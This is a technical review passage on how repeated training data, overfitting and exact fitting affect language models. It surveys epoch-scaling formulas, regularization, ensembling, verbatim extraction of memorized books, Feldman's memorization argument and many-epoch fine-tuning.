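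Here $\Delta L$ is the excess held-out loss in bits per byte, and $N_{\text{total}}$ counts all parameters, including embeddings. The variable $z$ is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The formula accounts for 96 percent of the variation among the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was large enough to measure reliably.

Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, $R_c$, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half a fresh one. It hardly depends on model size but grows with the training budget:

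$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}.$$

This gives four to five epochs at small budgets and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

A model with 300 million total parameters that trains for four epochs on 6 billion unique tokens processes 24 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter. It makes three extra epochs and has 20 unique tokens per parameter, so $z = 3/20 = 0.15$. The predicted excess loss is $0.0203 \times 0.15^{1.07} = 0.0027$ bits per byte (about 0.008 nats per token), barely above the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong treat as the smallest difference they can resolve. Four epochs is well below the critical count of about 7.7, so the 18 billion repeated tokens should be worth at least 9 billion fresh ones. If the developer kept training on the same text, the critical count would rise with the total budget, and the run would reach it at about 9.5 epochs.

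None of this brings the model close to fitting its training data exactly. At 1.5 tokens per parameter, it could store about 450 million tokens, less than a tenth of its corpus. Repeating the data for four epochs does little harm here because the model can't fit much of the text exactly.

With much less text, however, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that could be compared with a one-epoch run on the same text ended with a higher held-out loss than that run. A formula that only discounts repeated tokens can't produce such an increase. The worst run ended 3.21 bits per byte above its one-epoch counterpart. That puts its total loss above 4, so its confident predictions about new text were worse than giving all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 3.5.

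### When larger models tolerate fewer epochs

A larger model should make fewer epochs unless it also gets proportionally more unique text. In the example above, a model with 3 billion parameters and the same 6 billion unique tokens would have only two unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs would give $z = 1.5$ and an excess loss of 0.031 bits per byte, almost 12 times that of the smaller model. With 60 billion unique tokens, $z$ would be 0.15 again and the predicted excess loss would match the smaller model's.

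Chai and Xiong tested the first case by training eight models, with 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion tokens. Held-out loss clearly rose within 32 epochs for the five largest models, but the three smallest showed no clear rise within 64 epochs.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs at lowest held-out loss | Change in loss from 1 epoch to 32 (bits per byte) |
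|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | +0.496 |

Held-out loss started rising even in a model far too small to fit its corpus exactly. A token carries about 4.5 bits for models this weak, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they can store about 0.8 tokens per parameter. The 127-million-parameter model could therefore store only about a tenth of its corpus, yet its held-out loss began to rise after 15 epochs. Only the two models that could store most or all of the corpus ended up worse than they had been after one epoch.

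The 511-million-parameter model provides a more direct measurement. Its lowest measured held-out loss was 0.99 bits per byte, after eight epochs, and further epochs did not help. At that point, its loss on text it had trained on was 0.89, about nine tenths of its held-out loss.

In the second case, the amount of unique text grew with model size. Seven models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters were each trained on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 at every size. On computer code from GitHub, it drifted down from 3.1 to 2.5.

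The same variable, $z$, accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Muennighoff's four epochs, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, correspond to a $z$ of about 0.6 and an excess loss of 0.01 bits per byte. Hernandez's small subset had very few tokens per parameter and was repeated many times, so its $z$ was large. In 2023, Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that repetition harms larger models more, but they kept the corpus fixed, so their larger models also had fewer tokens per parameter.

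### How the repeats are arranged

The timing of repeats can change a model's loss a lot, even when model size, unique tokens and the number of epochs stay the same. In one experiment, Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion tokens into blocks and trained on each block several times in a row before moving to the next. Held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than with ordinary epochs, in which the model sees all the text once before any of it repeats. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

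Consecutive repetition also nearly closed the gap between seen and unseen text. For the 511-million-parameter model, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte after eight passes. The model most likely overfitted each block while training on it, then lost that fit while training on later blocks, much as models trained for a single pass lose most of what they gain on early text. A small gap is therefore evidence against interpolation, but it does not show that repetition was harmless.

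The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens each. The loss on every source kept falling until four or eight epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss generally rose more on sources with more predictable tokens. This is surprising if the harm comes from fitting noise, since predictable text contains less noise. One possible explanation is that predictable text takes fewer bits to store, so a model of a given size can get closer to fitting it exactly, but with only seven sources this is a guess.

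### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can become with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters, or seven for each token. Under standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model improved for several epochs and then got worse, while its training loss kept falling. Larger models hardly helped. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

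The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With the learning rate and number of epochs retuned as well, held-out loss fell steadily with model size. Extrapolating a curve through the four sizes gives a loss of 3.43 nats per token for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe at its best. The gain for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was measured directly, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match it.

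For the 300-million-parameter model, the best standard run made 8 epochs, and the best run with tuned weight decay made 16. The tuned run improved much more slowly at first but ended with lower loss on both its training text and held-out text. These results suggest that weight decay doesn't help just by keeping the model away from an exact fit, even though an exact fit requires very large weights.

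How closely the model fitted its training text matters a great deal for benign overfitting, but Kim and colleagues plot these training losses only as curves and don't give the final values. An exact fit after 16 epochs seems unlikely, because models of similar size have needed many more passes over much smaller datasets to reach one. These runs show that predictions can improve when a model fits its training text more closely, but they don't establish that this holds for an exact fit.

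Ensembling, which averages the next-token scores of models trained on the same text from different random starting points and in different orders, lowered the loss further. Three 300-million-parameter models together had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With infinitely many such models, the estimated loss is 3.34. It drops to 3.27 if each model trains for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which makes each one overfit more on its own. If the models are also infinitely large, the estimate is 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach.

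### A theory of late overfitting

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) offer an explanation, based on a simplified model, for why models that overfit more would make a better ensemble. Each predictor is a linear function of $N$ random features of the input, trained by repeated passes over the same $P$ examples. They analyze the interpolation threshold, $N = P$, and assume that the targets contain no noise.

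Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be the average squared error of one predictor. Let $C_{\text{cross}}$ be the average product of the errors that two predictors with different random features make on the same input, which measures the error they share. The loss of an ensemble of $E$ predictors is then

$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}.$$

Late in training, $C_{\text{self}}$ grows with the square root of training time, while $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded. The predictors therefore differ on the growing part of the error, and averaging divides that part by $E$. This lets the ensemble learn from the data for longer before overfitting outweighs the benefit. The randomness of the features and of the sample is enough to produce these effects, even without label noise.

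Yang and colleagues also trained language models without weight decay on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. For a model with 85 million parameters, held-out loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose while training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest (680 million parameters). With the same training compute, an ensemble of four models reached a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of a single model twice as wide.

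These results fit the theory only roughly. In the theory, the error grows without limit only at the interpolation threshold, and it stops growing when the number of features is clearly above or below the number of examples. But the language models got worse across a tenfold range of corpus sizes, from about 0.12 to 1.2 unique tokens per parameter. It is also unclear which quantities in a transformer correspond to $N$ and $P$, and Yang and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement.

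Yang and colleagues found that the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew. Kim and colleagues, and also Chai and Xiong, found the opposite, that more unique text allows more epochs. The training schedule may explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest loss along runs with a constant learning rate, while the other two groups trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate before measuring the loss.

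### Sparse models and training loss near zero

The experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) come closest to an exact fit. They compared ordinary dense models with sparse ones that use the same number of parameters per token, from 80 million to 1 billion. The largest sparse model had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats, so more repetition meant less unique text. For instance, an 80-million-parameter model saw either 1.6 billion different tokens once or 50 million tokens 32 times.

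Sparse models did better than dense ones on unique text but suffered more from repetition. Repetition noticeably worsened their held-out loss at four passes, compared with eight for dense models, and by 32 passes the dense models had overtaken them. The harm depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, even though the sparse models used only 80 million per token. This agrees with Chai and Xiong's use of total parameters in $z$.

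The overfitting may arise partly because each expert trains on only some of the text. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, settles early. In the 80-million-parameter models, more than 95 percent of tokens kept the same main expert between checkpoints by the end of training. When data is repeated, each expert thus trains on the same small share again and again. But dropout greatly reduced the overfitting without making the routing less fixed, so Jha and colleagues attribute the overfitting mostly to what the experts learn.

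Training loss fell below 0.01 nats per token, which is an exact fit for practical purposes, at 512 passes for the dense model with 80 million parameters and at 160 passes for the one with 200 million. These models trained on about 3 million and 25 million unique tokens, or 0.04 and 0.13 tokens per parameter. They needed well over a hundred passes even though they had the capacity to store several times as much text.

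In the dense models, held-out loss rose slightly at eight passes over the data and sharply beyond 64. Scores on other tasks worsened in a similar pattern, so repetition did more than make the models' probabilities overconfident. By contrast, the image classifiers in the Deep Bootstrap experiments kept low error rates while their test losses grew.

At still higher repetition, held-out loss fell again. This looks like the second descent of double descent, but the runs with more passes also had less distinct text. In a few runs, Jha and colleagues used up to $2^{20}$ passes, which with a budget of 1.6 billion tokens leaves about 1,500 distinct tokens, or roughly two pages of text. As repetition increased toward that extreme, held-out loss levelled off and in some cases rose again. A model trained on two pages of text is a poor one, so a fall in loss at this extreme only means that some other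 amount of repetition was even worse.

A plausible explanation is that a model fits a tiny dataset early in training, after which the gradients are close to zero and the weights hardly move. With a somewhat larger dataset, the model spends the whole run memorizing, and its weights move much further. A similar pattern appears when only part of the text repeats. Chai and Xiong cite experiments by Jessica Chudnovsky and colleagues (2026) in which 10 percent of the training tokens came from text repeated up to 20,000 times. Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage.

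Jha and colleagues also mixed unique web text with code or scientific papers repeated up to 32 times. Loss on new code rose with repetition in much the same way whether code made up a tenth of the training tokens or all of them. Loss on new scientific papers rose less when papers were a smaller part of the mixture, perhaps because web text resembles them more than it resembles code. In both cases, loss on web text rose only when the repeated source made up at least half of the tokens. A developer could therefore overfit one source without seeing loss rise on the others.

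When Jha and colleagues gave the 80-million-parameter models four times as many training tokens, the effect of a given number of passes hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with Chai and Xiong's formula, according to which the effect should have shrunk by more than three quarters because each parameter had four times as much unique text. Either the formula does not apply to Jha and colleagues' training setup, or the effect of repetition depends less on the amount of text than the formula implies.

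### Regularization and changes to the text

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the largest difference in Jha and colleagues' experiments. With enough dropout, sparse models outperformed dense ones even at 64 passes, although high dropout hurt performance when there was little repetition. Weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4 had almost no effect. Kim and colleagues' best values began at 0.8, above that range, so the two results are compatible. None of the methods fully matched training on unique text.

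Chai and Xiong randomly varied how a 45-million-parameter model's training text was split into tokens, so that the same sentence appeared as a different token sequence on each pass. Compared with training without this variation, held-out loss was 0.010 bits per byte higher at four epochs but 0.154 lower at 16. Between four and 16 epochs, loss rose by 0.054 with the variation and by 0.218 without it.

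Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a second model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The second model reached a loss of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. The synthetic text added no new information about the world, so it must have helped by regularizing the training.

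Diffusion language models have this kind of variation built in. The common type learns to fill in randomly hidden words, which differ on each pass. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) reported that such models gain more from repeated text than ordinary models do, and overtake them when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. It is also harder for diffusion models to fit their training text exactly, because each way of hiding words in a passage is a separate prediction task.

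### From small models to frontier models

When a model trains repeatedly on the same text, held-out loss falls for the first few epochs and then rises, usually long before training loss nears zero. Held-out loss did not stay flat in any experiment that reached near-zero training loss, and it fell again only when there was almost no unique text. Overfitting this completely was clearly harmful in pretraining from scratch. Strong weight decay and ensembling can delay the rise or remove it over the range tested. A very large, heavily regularized model might be able to fit its text exactly and still predict new text well, but no one has yet demonstrated this.

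All of these measurements come from models far smaller than frontier ones. The largest had 2 billion parameters in Chai and Xiong's experiments, 8.5 billion in Jha's and 9 billion in Muennighoff's. Applying the formula for excess loss to bigger models is an extrapolation, but the larger Loopie model, with 20 billion parameters, provides a rough check. It was trained for four epochs on 570 billion tokens, which gives a $z$ of about 0.1 and a predicted excess loss of 0.002 bits per byte. Gao and colleagues noticed no overfitting, which is consistent with an excess that small.

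A model with a trillion parameters that made four epochs over 15 trillion tokens would have a $z$ of 0.2 and a predicted penalty of 0.004 bits per byte. The dense models that reached near-zero training loss had $z$ values of about 1,300 and 13,000. The exact penalty at frontier scale is uncertain because it depends on weight decay, architecture and the mixture of sources. But a few epochs over a huge corpus are so far from the conditions that produced an exact fit that errors in the formula would hardly matter.

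## What verbatim extraction shows about exact fitting

The small models that reached near-zero training loss needed well over a hundred passes over their text. Yet some much larger models, trained in the ordinary way, can recite long passages from famous novels. A model can recite a passage reliably only if it gives each token a high probability, which means its loss on that passage is very low. How much we can infer from this about the rest of the training data depends on how researchers choose the passages they test.

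### From a recited passage to its loss

The standard test starts with 100 tokens of text from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and check whether it produces the next 50, the suffix. In the original form of the test, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so it either reproduces the suffix or fails. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with the probability $p$ that the model produces the suffix when it samples its tokens at random. If $q_t$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the suffix, after the true text before it, then

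$$p = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{50}, \qquad \text{mean loss per token} = -\frac{\ln p}{50}.$$

When the probability $p$ of producing a 50-token suffix is one half, the mean loss is $0.693/50$, or about 0.014 nats per token. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of 98.6 percent, which is an almost exact fit. Even a suffix that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a loss of only 0.14 nats per token. A model with a loss of 1.73 nats per token, roughly GPT-3's loss on new text, would produce a 50-token suffix less than once in $10^{37}$ attempts. Researchers usually restrict sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which raises $p$ a little, so the true loss is slightly higher than the formula gives.

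Success on the original test requires only that the correct token be the most probable one at every step. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.6 each time would pass, even though random sampling would produce the suffix about once in 120 billion attempts.

The original test is also easy to fail, because one wrong token in 50 is enough. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested passages that an earlier exhaustive search had listed as memorized by the Pythia models. This version of the test used 32 tokens of prefix and 32 of suffix, and about 10 to 20 percent of the passages failed. Only a small share of the tokens differed, and Eichin and colleagues suspect that tiny numerical differences between computer systems were the cause.

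Both forms of the test can miss an exact fit because they give the model a prefix of only 50 tokens. In training, a model often predicts a token from hundreds or thousands of earlier ones, and an exact fit requires perfect predictions only with that full context. A model that needs more than 50 tokens of context to reproduce a passage may therefore fit it exactly and still fail the test.

### Early measurements of extraction

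In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues identified by hand about 600 memorized examples in the output of GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found far more by prompting models with their training data. It mainly studied the GPT-Neo family, models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile.

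One sample deliberately over-represented duplicated text, with 1,000 sequences at each level of repetition. The share of sequences a model could reproduce rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, number of copies and prompt length. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model reproduced 33 percent when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 percent with 450 tokens.

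These percentages describe heavily duplicated text, not the Pile as a whole. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences from the Pile, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7 percent of them, and the smallest model 4 percent. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different collection, reproduced 2 percent, so some of these endings were easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1 percent of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

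Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing exact duplicates before training reduced the share that a model reproduced from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference, perhaps because it always misses some near-copies. The largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce some sequences that occurred thousands of times, although it got many of these right except for a few unimportant characters.

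### Books in open-weight models

Averages over random passages can hide works that a model has memorized almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models had trained on. They picked half of the books at random and half by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

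For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward about ten characters at a time and calculated the probability of each window's suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Its coverage of the Harry Potter book was 96.3 percent. The table shows how coverage of that book falls as the test becomes stricter, for three models all trained on Books3. The losses are calculated from the formula above.

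| Minimum probability of the suffix | Maximum mean loss (nats per token) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.092 | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.046 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.014 | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.08% |

At the strictest level, Llama 3.1 70B fits more than 40% of the book almost exactly, with only 50 tokens of context. Coverage somewhat overstates how close the fit typically is, because a character counts if any of the many overlapping suffixes that contain it passes.

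Most books had far lower coverage. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4 percent in every model. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

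Copies elsewhere on the web probably explain part of this variation. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that are common online. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce a few short parts of one book, including its quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

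Longer prompts again extracted more text. Increasing the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent, but the gains levelled off and parts of the book were still not extracted.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover all of the Harry Potter book in one continuous run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and searched for the most probable continuation, feeding the model's output back as context. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, which they inserted when the model would otherwise have stopped. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match. This is stronger evidence of an exact fit than the window test, because an early mistake could have led the model away from the text permanently. But the case is extreme, and Cooper and colleagues describe it as unrepresentative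 of most books they tested.

At 2.4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about a millionth of the storage of a 70-billion-parameter model. If all the books in Books3 were that long, the whole collection would take up a fifth of it, leaving less for trillions of tokens of other text.

Models without public weights can also recite training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models and extracted nearly all the text of four books from one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text. They could not measure loss because they had no access to the models' token probabilities.

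### Memorized text and predictable text

A model may complete a passage correctly because it has stored the wording or because the next words are easy to guess. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a string therefore doesn't prove memorization, and add that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, accept that reproducing a passage does not by itself prove that a model memorized it, but argue that a comparison with unseen text can establish whether it did. A model cannot have memorized text it never saw, so if it gives a training passage a much higher probability than comparable new passages, general predictability is unlikely to explain the difference.

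One extraction test used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. It compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, when the model's training data ends, with 5,000 from articles dated 2024. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced the suffix for 7.54 percent of the passages it had trained on and 1.84 percent of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

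Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, each with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they set the threshold for memorization at the probability of the most probable 50-token suffix in the later book. The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below the 0.1 percent used in the earlier study of books. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

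A passage can count as memorized in this sense even if the model is far from fitting it exactly. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was $10^{-21}$, which corresponds to a loss of 0.97 nats per token and a typical probability of 38 percent for the correct token. The model has clearly retained something about a passage at this threshold, since no comparable new passage scored as high, but its predictions for many of the words remain uncertain. Only 12.3 percent of the book consisted of text that 100,000 attempts would almost certainly reproduce word for word. Each suffix in that text has a loss of about 0.2 nats per token or less.

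A model may also have almost no loss on a table of consecutive numbers without fitting any noise, because it has learned to count. Extraction is evidence about benign overfitting only when the model reproduces choices it could not have predicted without having trained on the text. This is why the comparison with new text matters even if one only wants to know the training loss.

### Feldman's argument for fitting rare examples

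Learning well may require fitting unpredictable details. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues this for classification. A class can contain many small groups, as the class "bird" contains many species seen from different angles. In realistic data, a few groups are common and many are rare, so some will appear only once in a training set.

A learner that does not fit such a single example will probably misclassify new members of the example's group. This adds no error if the group is so rare that it never appears again, but the added error is noticeable if the group makes up about one in $n$ of all cases, where $n$ is the size of the training set. One example is not enough to determine which kind of group it came from, so the best policy is to fit all such examples, including those from groups that will never reappear.

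Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the expected error:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{single examples not fitted}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible groups, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common group is proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones from their group, and each of these that the learner doesn't fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. If there are ten classes and the learner guesses the labels of these examples, its error will be about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible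 error of about 15 percent.

Experiments on images support the idea. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training set noticeably lowered accuracy, and that many of them looked similar to a test image that the network then got wrong.

Feldman's argument does not require a model to fit every training example exactly. He counts a label as memorized if the model is much more likely to predict it after training with the example than without it. A model can memorize some labels in this sense while getting many others wrong. When labels are noisy, fitting every example may no longer be best. A model does better to ignore a wrong label in a common group, because it can learn the right answer from the group's other examples.

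The theorem is about labels and error rates, so applying it to text requires some care. Suppose a single document names the architect of a small-town library. A model that stores the name can predict it whenever the library comes up again, but the sentence around the name will probably never recur, so storing its exact wording brings little benefit. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to retain rare facts, but a much weaker reason to expect them to fit whole passages exactly. Feldman does cite later work in which, for some kinds of data, a near-optimal learner must retain information about entire examples. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

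Most of the passages that models recite are not the rare ones Feldman's argument is about. Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely memorized text inserted only once, and the infrequent sequences their largest model reproduced tended to be easy to complete.

Eichin and colleagues compared 32 memorized passages that had more than five copies in the training data with 32 that had up to five, and included equal numbers of unmemorized passages. At checkpoints throughout training, they calculated how an update on each kind of text would change the loss on a passage. Updates on other text tended to undo the model's fit to heavily copied passages, which suggests that maintaining the fit takes repetition. Such updates made little difference on average to the fit to rare memorized passages, so a few exposures could be enough to maintain it.

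In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on both kinds of memorized passage fell below the loss on unmemorized passages within the first 1 percent of training. But the comparison matched passages by number of copies and not by predictability, so some of the early difference may be because the memorized passages were easier to predict.

### Local and global interpolation

A model interpolates locally if its loss is close to the minimum on some of its training passages, and globally if its loss is close to the minimum on all of them. If a model reproduces a training passage with high probability, that proves local but not global interpolation. If the passage's wording is also distinctive and the model assigns far lower probability to comparable new text, that proves the model has fitted choices of wording it could not have predicted.

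Low extraction rates are good evidence against global interpolation. Short suffixes provide better evidence than long ones because they are less likely to contain a stray error. If OLMo 2 32B had correctly predicted 99 percent of the tokens in the 10-token Wikipedia suffixes, it would have reproduced at least 90 percent of the suffixes, however its errors were distributed. It reproduced 7.54 percent. A longer prefix would have helped, but the rate would have to rise twelvefold to reach 90 percent. Wikipedia is also one of the likelier places for an exact fit, since it is small enough for a model of this size to store and developers often favor it.

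The results on benign overfitting do not automatically carry over to a model that fits only some passages exactly. Heavily copied text meets some of the theorems' conditions, since the model trains on it many times, has ample capacity for it, and cannot predict much of its wording in advance. But the theorems describe the solution that training reaches when a model fits its entire sample exactly. A language model memorizing a novel also trains on trillions of tokens that it cannot fit exactly, and those tokens shape the same weights. No theorem shows that training then reaches the simplest solution that fits the novel.

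The theorems are also about error on new examples drawn from the same source as the fitted ones. Famous novels and software licenses are not a random sample of text, so it is unclear what the new examples would be. They could be further copies of the same works, in which case a model that fits those works exactly would also predict the new examples correctly. If they are ordinary documents instead, the model's success on them may come entirely from the rest of its training data.

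If a model can recite a novel and still write well about other subjects, that is weak evidence that the exact fit is harmless, because the novel is such a small part of the data that some damage could easily go unnoticed. A better test is to train a similar model without the repeated text and compare the two on new documents. In experiments close to this, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition did considerable harm.

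## Supervised fine-tuning on small datasets

In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns from prompts paired with good responses. These datasets are often small enough for the model to fit exactly, so an exact fit depends mainly on how long developers train the model.

Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop fine-tuning. For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. Held-out loss started to rise after one epoch, but people preferred the responses of models trained for longer. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, for 15 epochs on only 1,000 examples. It became a capable assistant, and its responses also improved while its held-out loss got worse.

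### Loss drops between epochs

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) describes a strange training curve from a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. After some early progress, the loss stayed nearly flat within each epoch and then dropped abruptly at the start of the next. It fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and to under 0.2 after the second. Howard and Whitaker suspected a bug in their training software, but other people had seen the same pattern with different code.

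They attribute the drop in loss to the model memorizing questions after seeing them once, which shows in the logged loss only when the questions repeat. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of 45 percent for the correct answer, and a loss of 0.2 to 82 percent. Two passes therefore took the model much of the way to an exact fit.

To test this, Howard and Whitaker trained a model for two epochs with the questions in the same order, raising and lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, the loss was lowest on questions the model had first seen while the learning rate was high. The loss then rose again on questions from the end of the first epoch, when the learning rate had been low. Bergsma and colleagues found a similar effect of the learning rate in pretraining.

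A companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, describes a simpler check in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on coding instructions. The drops appeared after three epochs on 5,000 examples but not after one epoch on 15,000.

The smaller Loopie model's loss showed no such drops over ten passes, probably because it had far more data to store and because each update averaged over far more text than the 8 examples used in the Llama 2 runs.

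In one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, held-out loss got worse in the third epoch while accuracy on held-out questions kept improving. The model had become overconfident, but it ranked the answers better than before.

### Many epochs on a few reasoning examples

Developers usually prepare a model for long reasoning by fine-tuning it on worked solutions that run to thousands of tokens, often written by a stronger model. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze et al., 2026) compares training on many examples with training for many epochs on fewer examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. The experiments used three pretrained models, Olmo3-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The examples came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

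In the main comparison, every run made 51,200 updates, with one example per update. One run used 51,200 examples once each, another used 25,600 examples twice each, and so on down to 400 examples used 128 times each. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run, so any bias from this choice should favor that run.

The table gives the models' token accuracy on 200 of the training examples, followed by their average accuracy on three tests: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, each with 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. All figures are percentages.

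| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: tokens | Olmo3-7B: tests | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: tests | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 76.6 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 79.4 | 18.9 | 81.5 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 84.2 | 25.4 | 88.5 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 91.6 | 33.4 | 96.1 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 99.9 | 25.7 |
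| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 |

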